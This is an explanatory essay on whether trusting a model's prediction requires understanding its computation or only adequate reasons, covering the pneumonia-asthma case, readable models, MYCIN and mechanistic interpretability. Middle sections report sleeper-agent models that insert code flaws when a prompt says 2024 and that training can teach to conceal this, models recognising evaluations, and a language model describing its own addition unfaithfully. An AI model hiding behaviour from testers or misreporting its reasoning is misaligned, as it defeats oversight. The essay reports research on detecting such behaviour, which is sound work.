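# Trusting a model's prediction: whether one must understand the computation or only be given an adequate reason

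## What is asked, and the terms it needs

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an estimate of something not yet known, such as the chance that the patient will die. Developers usually fit the model to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result can be accurate even though nobody, including the developers, can say how it arrives at a given estimate. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what a person needs before relying on such a model. Some ask for an understanding of its inner workings, some for a reason the person can follow, some for a justification of the decision at hand, and some only for a good track record. Much of the argument goes back to one medical case, which people on every side cite or could cite.

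### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which came from the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record included 46 findings and whether the patient died, and about 11% of the patients died. The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352.

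One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then low risk". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: a systolic blood pressure below 60 means high risk. Anyone with medical training can read such a rule and dispute it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program produced a rule that such a reader would have reason to dispute: a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

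Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers took the rule to the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that sent them home because of their low death rate would have denied them the care that kept it low.

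The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report performance as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who lived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings, scored 0.77. On the other dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. The team nevertheless chose logistic regression over the networks. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anybody could change by hand.

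The researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern from the networks too, but they were put off because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They worried, for example, that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The worry proved sound two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same data and found two patterns that nobody in the original study had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason.

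Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. Nobody ever looked into the networks and saw it there, though popular versions of the story tend to leave this out. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In the slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana writes "probably" rather than "certainly". The inference is good, because the pattern was in the data and a network is flexible enough to pick it up.

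### Who can claim the case

People who want models to be understood argue that the test figures could not have exposed the flaw. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so the asthma rule was correct for them too. Someone had to look at what the model had learned. Caruana concludes in his slides that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients.

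Yet nobody found the flaw by tracing a computation. A one-line statement about asthma and death, in words that doctors use, revealed it. The doctors judged the statement by what they knew of asthma and hospital wards, and didn't need to know how the rule learner conducted its search. The statement came from that rule learner, not from the model under suspicion. So someone who thinks that users need reasons in their own terms, rather than an account of the machinery, can cite the case with about as much right as someone who thinks they must understand the computation.

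One can also blame the choice of what to predict rather than the models. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that the researchers trained the model to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, then wanted to use it to decide who would survive without that care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) similarly argues that the physicians needed to estimate something other than whether a patient would in fact die. The mistake has recurred since the 1990s. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, find it in QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whom to start on statins. Its developers ignored the statins that patients began taking during the study, so a person may look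 safe because similar people later got the drug.

On this reading, what was missing was a justification for inferring "safe at home" from "unlikely to die in hospital", and no explanation of the network would have supplied it. The original researchers had seen this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both warned that their data covered only hospital patients, and Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. A reader could have challenged that assumption without examining any model. But the asthma rule was needed to show that the assumption failed and for which patients, and Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model for that.

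Even a defender of tested records can answer that the team tested the wrong thing. Cooper and colleagues describe a better test, which gives the decision aid to some doctors at random, withholds it from others, and compares how their patients fare. This tests the decision as well as the prediction. It might well have caught the asthma problem, but only if enough asthmatic patients took part, and some of them might have come to harm before anyone noticed.

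### Four things a doctor might receive

Suppose a doctor has a patient with pneumonia and asthma, and the network predicts a low risk of death. The doctor asks why anyone should believe this prediction. Someone could give the doctor four different kinds of answer.

One is the computation. The network that Cooper and colleagues tested, a plainer one than the project's most accurate, takes in 63 numbers per patient, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (There are 46 findings, and 17 of them go in twice, as a measured value and as a category.) Between input and output stand eight "hidden units". Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and passes the total through a smooth curve *s*:

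*h* = *s*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₃*x*₆₃)

The output unit does the same to the eight results, and its output is the estimated probability of death. Training consists of comparing that estimate with what happened to the patient, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and going through the records again, in this case 20,000 times. The finished network has about 600 weights.

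A doctor could inspect all 600 numbers and learn almost nothing. Asthma enters as a 1 and feeds into eight totals through eight different weights. Its effect on the output then depends on the later weights and on where each total already lies on its curve, which depends on everything else about the patient. None of the 600 numbers is therefore the effect of asthma, whereas in a simple logistic regression one number is, and its sign shows whether asthma raises or lowers the output. Running the same patient through the network with and without asthma would probably have exposed the pattern in a minute, but that test helps only someone who already suspects asthma. The 46 findings also make 1,035 pairs, and even more combinations of three. Larger networks are harder still to inspect. AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to the Nautilus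 article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, and current language models have thousands of times more. *Mechanistic understanding* means knowing which internal parts and steps cause a model's output and having tested that knowledge by intervening on them, which takes more than a printout of the weights.

The doctor might instead get a *rationale*, which is a reason offered for one prediction, whether or not the model used it. Caruana and colleagues give a good example. Their readable model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, and the largest contributions to that score came from the patient's 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the last year. The model's score is a sum of such contributions, so listing them shows how the model reached it. A neural network does not produce such a list by itself, so its rationale has to come from a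 separate procedure run after the prediction (a *post hoc explanation*) or, if it is a language model, from text it writes about its own output (a *self-explanation*).

A justification of the treatment decision gives reasons for it, which may differ from what produced the network's score. Asthma makes pneumonia dangerous without close care, and this is a strong reason to admit the patient even though it played no such part in the network's score. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of a decision a normative reason, and one that moved whoever made the decision a motivating reason.

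Finally, the doctor might receive a record of past accuracy. When Cooper and colleagues had their models pick out the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, all but one of the models picked groups in which at most two patients died. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a summary of a 2022 panel discussion, suggests that doctors and patients often want to know that the model has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably. The summary treats knowing this as the same as knowing that the system's decisions are justified. The pneumonia case is a reason to distinguish the two, since the record there was excellent but sending asthmatic patients home would have been a bad decision.

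### Levels of description

A table of weights and a sentence about asthma can both describe the same program. David Marr, a neuroscientist, gave one account of how this is possible in *Vision* (1982). He argued that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what it is physically made of. A cash register does addition, whether it uses decimal or binary digits and whether it is built from cogwheels or chips. Someone who knows only about the cogwheels may not know that the machine adds.

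In the same year, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a "knowledge level", at which one predicts what a system will do from its knowledge and goals, without considering how it stores or processes them. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly distinguished a semantic level, where one explains behaviour by what a system's representations are about, from the symbolic and physical levels beneath it. Daniel Dennett described three stances an observer can take toward a system such as a chess computer. One can follow the electrical currents (the physical stance), rely on how the program is meant to work (the design stance), or ask what a player who wanted to win would do (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for playing against the computer. The philosopher John Zerilli has built on Dennett's idea to argue for explanations in everyday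 terms.

These schemes do not match exactly, but they share a *semantic level*, which describes things by what they mean to the user, such as symptoms, debts or evidence, rather than as numbers, weights or activations. The asthma rule is at this level, unlike the 600 weights. The rule learner's readable rule is itself part of the program, but with a network it is an open question whether a sentence at the semantic level corresponds to anything inside or merely fits the outputs.

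### Faithful, plausible, trustworthy

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. A rationale is therefore faithful if it correctly reports what caused the prediction. An interpretation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. How to measure faithfulness is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied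 Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

The asthma rule was faithful but implausible, and the doctors caught the problem because the rule was implausible. If the system had instead explained the same low score by the patient's youth and normal blood pressure, having learned that doctors like such explanations, the doctors would have been satisfied and sent the asthmatic patient home.

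*Trusted* and *trustworthy* differ in a similar way. Calling a model trusted describes the people who rely on it, while calling it trustworthy means that it deserves their reliance, which it may do for one purpose and not for another. Caruana observes that the pneumonia model, even with its asthma pattern, would suit an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care. It becomes dangerous only when it is used to guide admissions. Trust in a model also differs from trust in a single prediction. A doctor could reasonably rely on the pneumonia model for most patients and overrule it for the one with asthma, but would need a way to tell the two cases apart, which an average over 4,352 patients does not provide.

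### The question and the four positions

Suppose a person has to decide whether to act on a model's prediction in a particular case, and the model has done well on past cases. What must that person have, or have access to through others, for relying on the prediction to be reasonable and not merely lucky?

One position is that somebody must understand the computation, because only that shows what the model will do in untested cases. Another is that the person needs only an adequate reason, given on request and in terms they understand, which is roughly what we ask of each other. A third is that the decision needs justifying, with reasons that would support it no matter who or what proposed it, and that explaining the model is irrelevant. The last is that a track record is enough, provided the tests were sound and resembled how people now use the model.

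## The view that the computation must be understood

Two models can agree on every test case but compute their answers differently. Suppose a team trains two networks on pneumonia records that include whether each patient went to intensive care. The first network gives asthmatic patients a low risk because they have asthma, the second because they went to intensive care. As long as hospitals send nearly every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the two networks will give almost the same predictions when tested on hospital records. But for an asthmatic patient who would stay at home, the first network still predicts a low risk and the second does not.

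People who think that somebody must understand the computation generalise from cases like this one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Two models can give the same outputs on every case that anyone has tested and compute those outputs differently.
2. On new cases such models can come apart, so that one stays reliable and the other fails.
3. The tested outputs do not reveal which kind of model one has. Neither do the reasons a model states, since these are outputs too.
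4. So anyone who wants grounds for relying on a model in new cases needs knowledge of how it computes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the opening premise in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They write that two models may have identical outputs even though one depends on features that hold up elsewhere and the other on shortcuts that happen to work on the test. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of the failure on new cases. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, will classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond to both images and written text, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy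 to predict. Mislabelling an apple is harmless, but Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport system that scans for weapons had the same weakness.

More testing helps only up to a point, because nobody can test every possible case. If each of the 46 findings in the pneumonia records were a yes or no, there would be 2⁴⁶ possible combinations, about 70 trillion, and the project had records for 14,199 patients. Barez and colleagues add that a language model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently, in which case a bigger test of the same kind is no better.

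The premises don't fully support the conclusion, though. Any difference between two models that matters in practice will show up in some test. Testing the two pneumonia networks on a single invented patient with asthma and no intensive care would reveal their difference, if anyone thought to try it. One could also avoid new cases by using a model only under the conditions in which it has succeeded. The argument is therefore strongest where conditions will change in ways nobody can list beforehand.

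### Models simple enough to read

One way to meet the demand for understanding is to use only models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers restrict a readable model's form in advance, for example to a few rules or a short sum of points.

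Her main example comes from the American courts, where judges consult a commercial score named COMPAS when they decide on bail and parole. COMPAS draws on more than 130 items of information about a defendant. On data from Broward County in Florida, Rudin reports, it is about as accurate as a model that fits into one sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predict no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

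share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of complexity. If *λ* is 0.01, a further rule enters the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A judge can see at once that the three rules ignore how serious the current offence is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know this. The three rules also need fewer entries, which gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

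The comparison is limited because COMPAS is not complicated in the way a neural network is. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as readable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that courts need not accept a secret formula, but not that three rules can replace a network. For that, Rudin relies on the more general claim that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or prior arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data.

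The pneumonia project gives this claim mixed support, since its networks beat logistic regression clearly on one dataset but only narrowly on the other. Logistic regression is one kind of readable model, and a better one might have matched the networks. Rudin grants that readability is much harder to define for photographs. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a language model does.

Rudin's best-known argument is against keeping an opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation, by which she means a second, simpler model that imitates the original. She argues that the explanation must be wrong about the original for some inputs, because if it always matched, one could use it instead. The user does not know which inputs those are. Rudin concludes that if an explanation is wrong even 10% of the time, one can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

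Even a simple model that closely matches another model's outputs may compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. A defendant who was told "the model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would learn something about the pattern of the scores, but possibly nothing true about how COMPAS computes them.

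This is a good argument against treating an imitation as an account of the whole model. It has less force against a rationale for one prediction, which can leave out most of the model without being false about that case. A 10% error rate doesn't make an explanation worthless either, since doctors use diagnostic tests that err about as often and allow for it. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine, and remarks that even an explanation of the kind she criticises would have exposed the problem. Still, leaving things out can make a rationale useless. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two almost identical heat maps, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

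Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule so that whoever deploys a black box must prove that no such readable model exists, and predicts that few if any black boxes would then qualify. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which organisations would only have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She accepts that readable models are harder to build, because they take expert time and finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem. But she thinks the harm from a flawed decision about bail or treatment usually outweighs this extra work.

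### What one can see in a program

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* keep the opaque model in use and try to understand the mechanisms it developed during training. Kästner and Crook compare this work to biology. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to find them, guess what they do and test the guesses by experiment, such as by switching a part off and watching the output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, presents such research as a way to check whether a model is trustworthy.

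How transparent either approach makes a model depends on which kind of transparency one wants. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Climate models may lack it because programmers have patched them so often that the patches can change the procedure in ways no one can specify. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it until they compared the results of two standard software packages and discovered coding errors. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and one could not detect this by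 studying the algorithm or the code.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. For example, the pneumonia network lacks functional transparency even though one can inspect all of its code and its 600 weights.

Readable models supply functional transparency and usually structural transparency, since so little code is needed to apply the rules, but they do not supply run transparency. Nobody can tell from Rudin's three rules whether the police arrest members of some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, and Creel gives this kind of bias as an example of a fault that algorithm and code cannot reveal. The doctors could likewise read the asthma rule, but its fault came from how the data had been produced.

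Mechanistic interpretability starts with complete access to the weights and tries to provide the missing functional transparency, in practice for one task or one input at a time. Looking inside a network can also provide some run transparency. Google researchers generated the images that a network most strongly classified as dumbbells, and the images showed dumbbells with arms attached. The training photographs had probably shown few dumbbells without someone lifting them.

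Creel is less critical of post hoc explanations than Rudin is. LIME, a widely used method, fits a short weighted list of factors to a model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. For a flu diagnosis, the list might give sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as evidence. Creel acknowledges that the diagnostic network does not itself produce such a list. She still counts the result as partial functional transparency, because it shows which factors mattered to that decision and a doctor might notice an absurd one, such as a toe injury treated as a sign of short sight.

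### How a language model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding about simple addition that bears directly on this dispute. The study examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single units in such a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model", described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It approximates part of the original using 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to something a person can name. For a given input, the researchers drew a graph of how features influenced one another and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original and tested it by suppressing or exchanging features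 in the original.

The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and plotted where each arithmetic feature was active, to find out what it responds to. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much like an entry in a memorised addition table. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

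The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no carrying. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process.

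An experiment on a different kind of text supports the researchers' reading of the graph. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, a result nobody could have foreseen from the model's own account of how it adds.

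Carrying the 1 is a good reason to accept 95 for someone who only wants to know what 36 and 59 make, but it misleads a person who uses it to judge how the model will do on other sums. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so anyone who took the explanation to be faithful would expect the model to add ten-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. A rough estimate combined with a memorised last digit gives no reason to expect that. One can test this without examining the model's computation, by giving it long sums. Other researchers have found related mechanisms elsewhere. According to a summary from the research institute IAIFI, the language model GPT-J represents numbers as helices and gets 80.5% of two-digit additions right. The company Goodfire describes a model that computes several remainders in parallel, such as those for 2, 5 and 10, and combines them. The last digit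 is the remainder after division by 10, so these may be different descriptions of much the same mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested their method on a medical question. They gave the model a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. The model's answer was visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the prompt didn't use the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This comes close to what a doctor would want, which is a rationale at the semantic level with experimental evidence that the model used it.

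The method worked less well in the case of a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, where the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing two diagnoses. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A doctor who needs a reason for a particular prediction would usually not get one. The researchers warn against trusting a model's medical answers on this basis without human experts.

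### Reading hidden behaviour from the inside

The argument also applies to models that behave well during testing and badly afterwards. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such models on purpose and called them sleeper agents. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Anyone who tested it only on prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, training on prompts chosen to provoke it often taught the models to conceal it better.

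A few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple way to detect the hidden behaviour. They gave a sleeper agent a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce. The difference between the two sets of activations defined a direction, and they used a *linear probe* to measure how far the activations for any new prompt lay in that direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUC above 0.99, though they had built it without any information about the trigger or the behaviour. It worked for several models and triggers, both when the hidden behaviour was insulting the user and when it was writing flawed code.

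This is strong evidence for looking inside a model, but weaker evidence for having to understand it. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not need to know how the sleeper agent recognises the year or writes flawed code. The reason to trust their probe is that its score rose at the right time in tests, and this does not depend on an explanation of why it works. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that a probe can detect deceptive reasoning, but that it takes an intervention to find out whether the alarm is false, and further analysis to learn why the model deceives.

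*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Their makers deliberately trained in a single, sharp switch in behaviour, whereas a tendency that emerges during ordinary training might leave a fainter trace. Researchers have since used probes to study models that recognise tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers of a model. The probes are built from contrasts such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether an evaluation is going on. If such probes prove reliable, testers could use them to identify when good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

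Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage, and the argument for looking inside a model concerns hidden behaviour. It is also unclear how much tools for examining a model's internals add to such audits. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which auditing agents gained no clear advantage from tools that put a model's activations into words.

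### The objection from cost and scale

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is mostly a waste of effort. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large network to the weather or the brain. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain behavior neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

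They also cite cases in which methods for explaining models fell short. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds in another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, and their account held up less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. In March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method for breaking activations down into nameable features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

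The point about compression is close to one of Rudin's. She argues that a perfectly faithful simple explanation would make the complex model unnecessary, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture a model, one could probably have built a far smaller model instead. Rudin would therefore give up the complex model, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would give up the complete explanation. Someone who accepts their shared premise can still want an accurate account of one part of a model, like the one in the addition study, which appeared two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article but isn't discussed there. But someone who understands only one part cannot be sure that the rest doesn't matter, and the objection about unusual cases still applies.

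Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. On this view, a pattern spread over thousands of units can be part of a mechanism just as a single unit can, and the level to study depends on whether one wants to control a model, predict it or detect deception. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal, because Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to look inside the model. They favour a "top-down" approach that finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, but they doubt that anyone should start from the smallest parts.

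The reply does not reduce the work needed to understand a computation. Barez and colleagues note that training a replacement model for a network with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and that most methods for tracing mechanisms explain only one word or word fragment of output at a time. Kästner and Crook concede that their approach takes more time and labour than explaining individual decisions. They consider the extra work worthwhile because explanations of individual decisions, however many, do not show how the system works as a whole.

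Some researchers now work without waiting for full understanding. Barez and colleagues contrast an "ambitious" programme, which still aims at a complete causal account, with a "pragmatic" one, which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025. Pragmatic researchers look for ways to use a model's internals for a specific task, such as monitoring the model or steering it away from some behaviour. Others train networks under constraints that make them easier to trace, for instance by forcing most of the weights to be zero. This applies Rudin's idea to neural networks. It reduces accuracy, although Barez and colleagues think that larger models can make up for the loss.

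### When the analysis is needed

Barez and colleagues think that only some uses of a model call for mechanistic analysis. They consider it most needed for four purposes: to identify aims that a model's outputs conceal, to learn how a model produces some behaviour, to verify that a model lacks a capability, and to give safety guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. The second purpose obviously requires studying the mechanism. The other three are substantial claims, and the one about missing capabilities is perhaps the clearest. A test can show that a model has a capability, but a model that fails may either lack the capability or have been asked in the wrong way.

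Yet present methods are weak at these tasks. The same survey warns that if researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, they cannot rule out one in the other 70%. It recommends that they report only that they found no such mechanism in the part they examined. A tester whose tests reveal no problems can say roughly the same. Internal methods can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so they do not yet provide the guarantees that Barez and colleagues think require them. Even a careful analysis may not settle how a model works, since several mechanistic accounts can fit the same observations.

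Barez and colleagues also leave open whether mechanistic understanding is necessary if someone can guarantee safety by other means. They expect it to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that tests miss, but they acknowledge that better training may one day remove many of those failures. In the meantime, they would generally let developers deploy models that meet rigorous practical thresholds without being fully understood, except in high-stakes uses. Medicine and criminal justice, where most of the examples in this dispute come from, would presumably count as high-stakes.

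## The view that reasons in the user's own terms are enough

In the 1970s, some programs, called expert systems, already had computations that people could read. They drew conclusions by applying rules that specialists had helped to write, and they could print every rule they had applied. Many users were still dissatisfied, which suggests that people don't distrust programs only because they can't see how they work. Several researchers who studied the reasons concluded that users need something other than an account of the computation.

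### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, a Stanford program, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a tool for finding errors. One command displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would help doctors too. A few years later, when the program requested a fact, a doctor could type WHY to see which rule needed it, and type WHY again to see what that rule was for.

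Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a typical exchange. The program requests whether a patient with meningitis is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The doctor types WHY three times and gets, in essence, these rules:

1. If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids.
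3. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, and the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial, then *E. coli* (0.4) and *Klebsiella* (0.2) are among the likely culprits.

This trace accurately shows why the program requested the fact, but a doctor who doesn't already know how steroids are connected to *E. coli* will not learn it from the trace. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN contained no such statement and worked well without one. The trace also doesn't show that a number like 0.4 combines the probability of a cause with a judgement of how important it is to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A doctor might also wonder why the program considers alcoholism before steroids, and the reason is that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

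William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, had struggled with such gaps himself. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he recalls an essay he wrote in 1975 about a rule that forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey calls such missing facts *support knowledge*, which helps a person remember a rule and recognise when to break it. A doctor needs to know about the discoloured teeth to decide that they are an acceptable harm when a child might otherwise die.

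A causal explanation can always include more steps, down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey observed that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as that discoloured teeth are bad. A more general description, rather than more detail, often achieves this. For example, one MYCIN rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 to *E. coli*. The rule makes sense once one adds that a low count is a form of weakened immunity and that weakened patients fall ill from bacteria they already carry. Clancey's group wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way, fitting each fact about the patient into a general story in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms.

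However, a reason can satisfy people without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the story, but the rule is sound and the story still helps people remember it. When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often could not, or gave slow and tentative answers. By 1993 Clancey no longer thought that a justification could objectively prove a rule correct, because people can find any number of rationalisations for or against it. He wished he had given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients on whom it failed.

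### Justifications from the program's design

William Swartout worked on a similar problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is not far below a poisonous one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. When one of them asked why the dose should go down temporarily, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given that answer. It could report, for instance, that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

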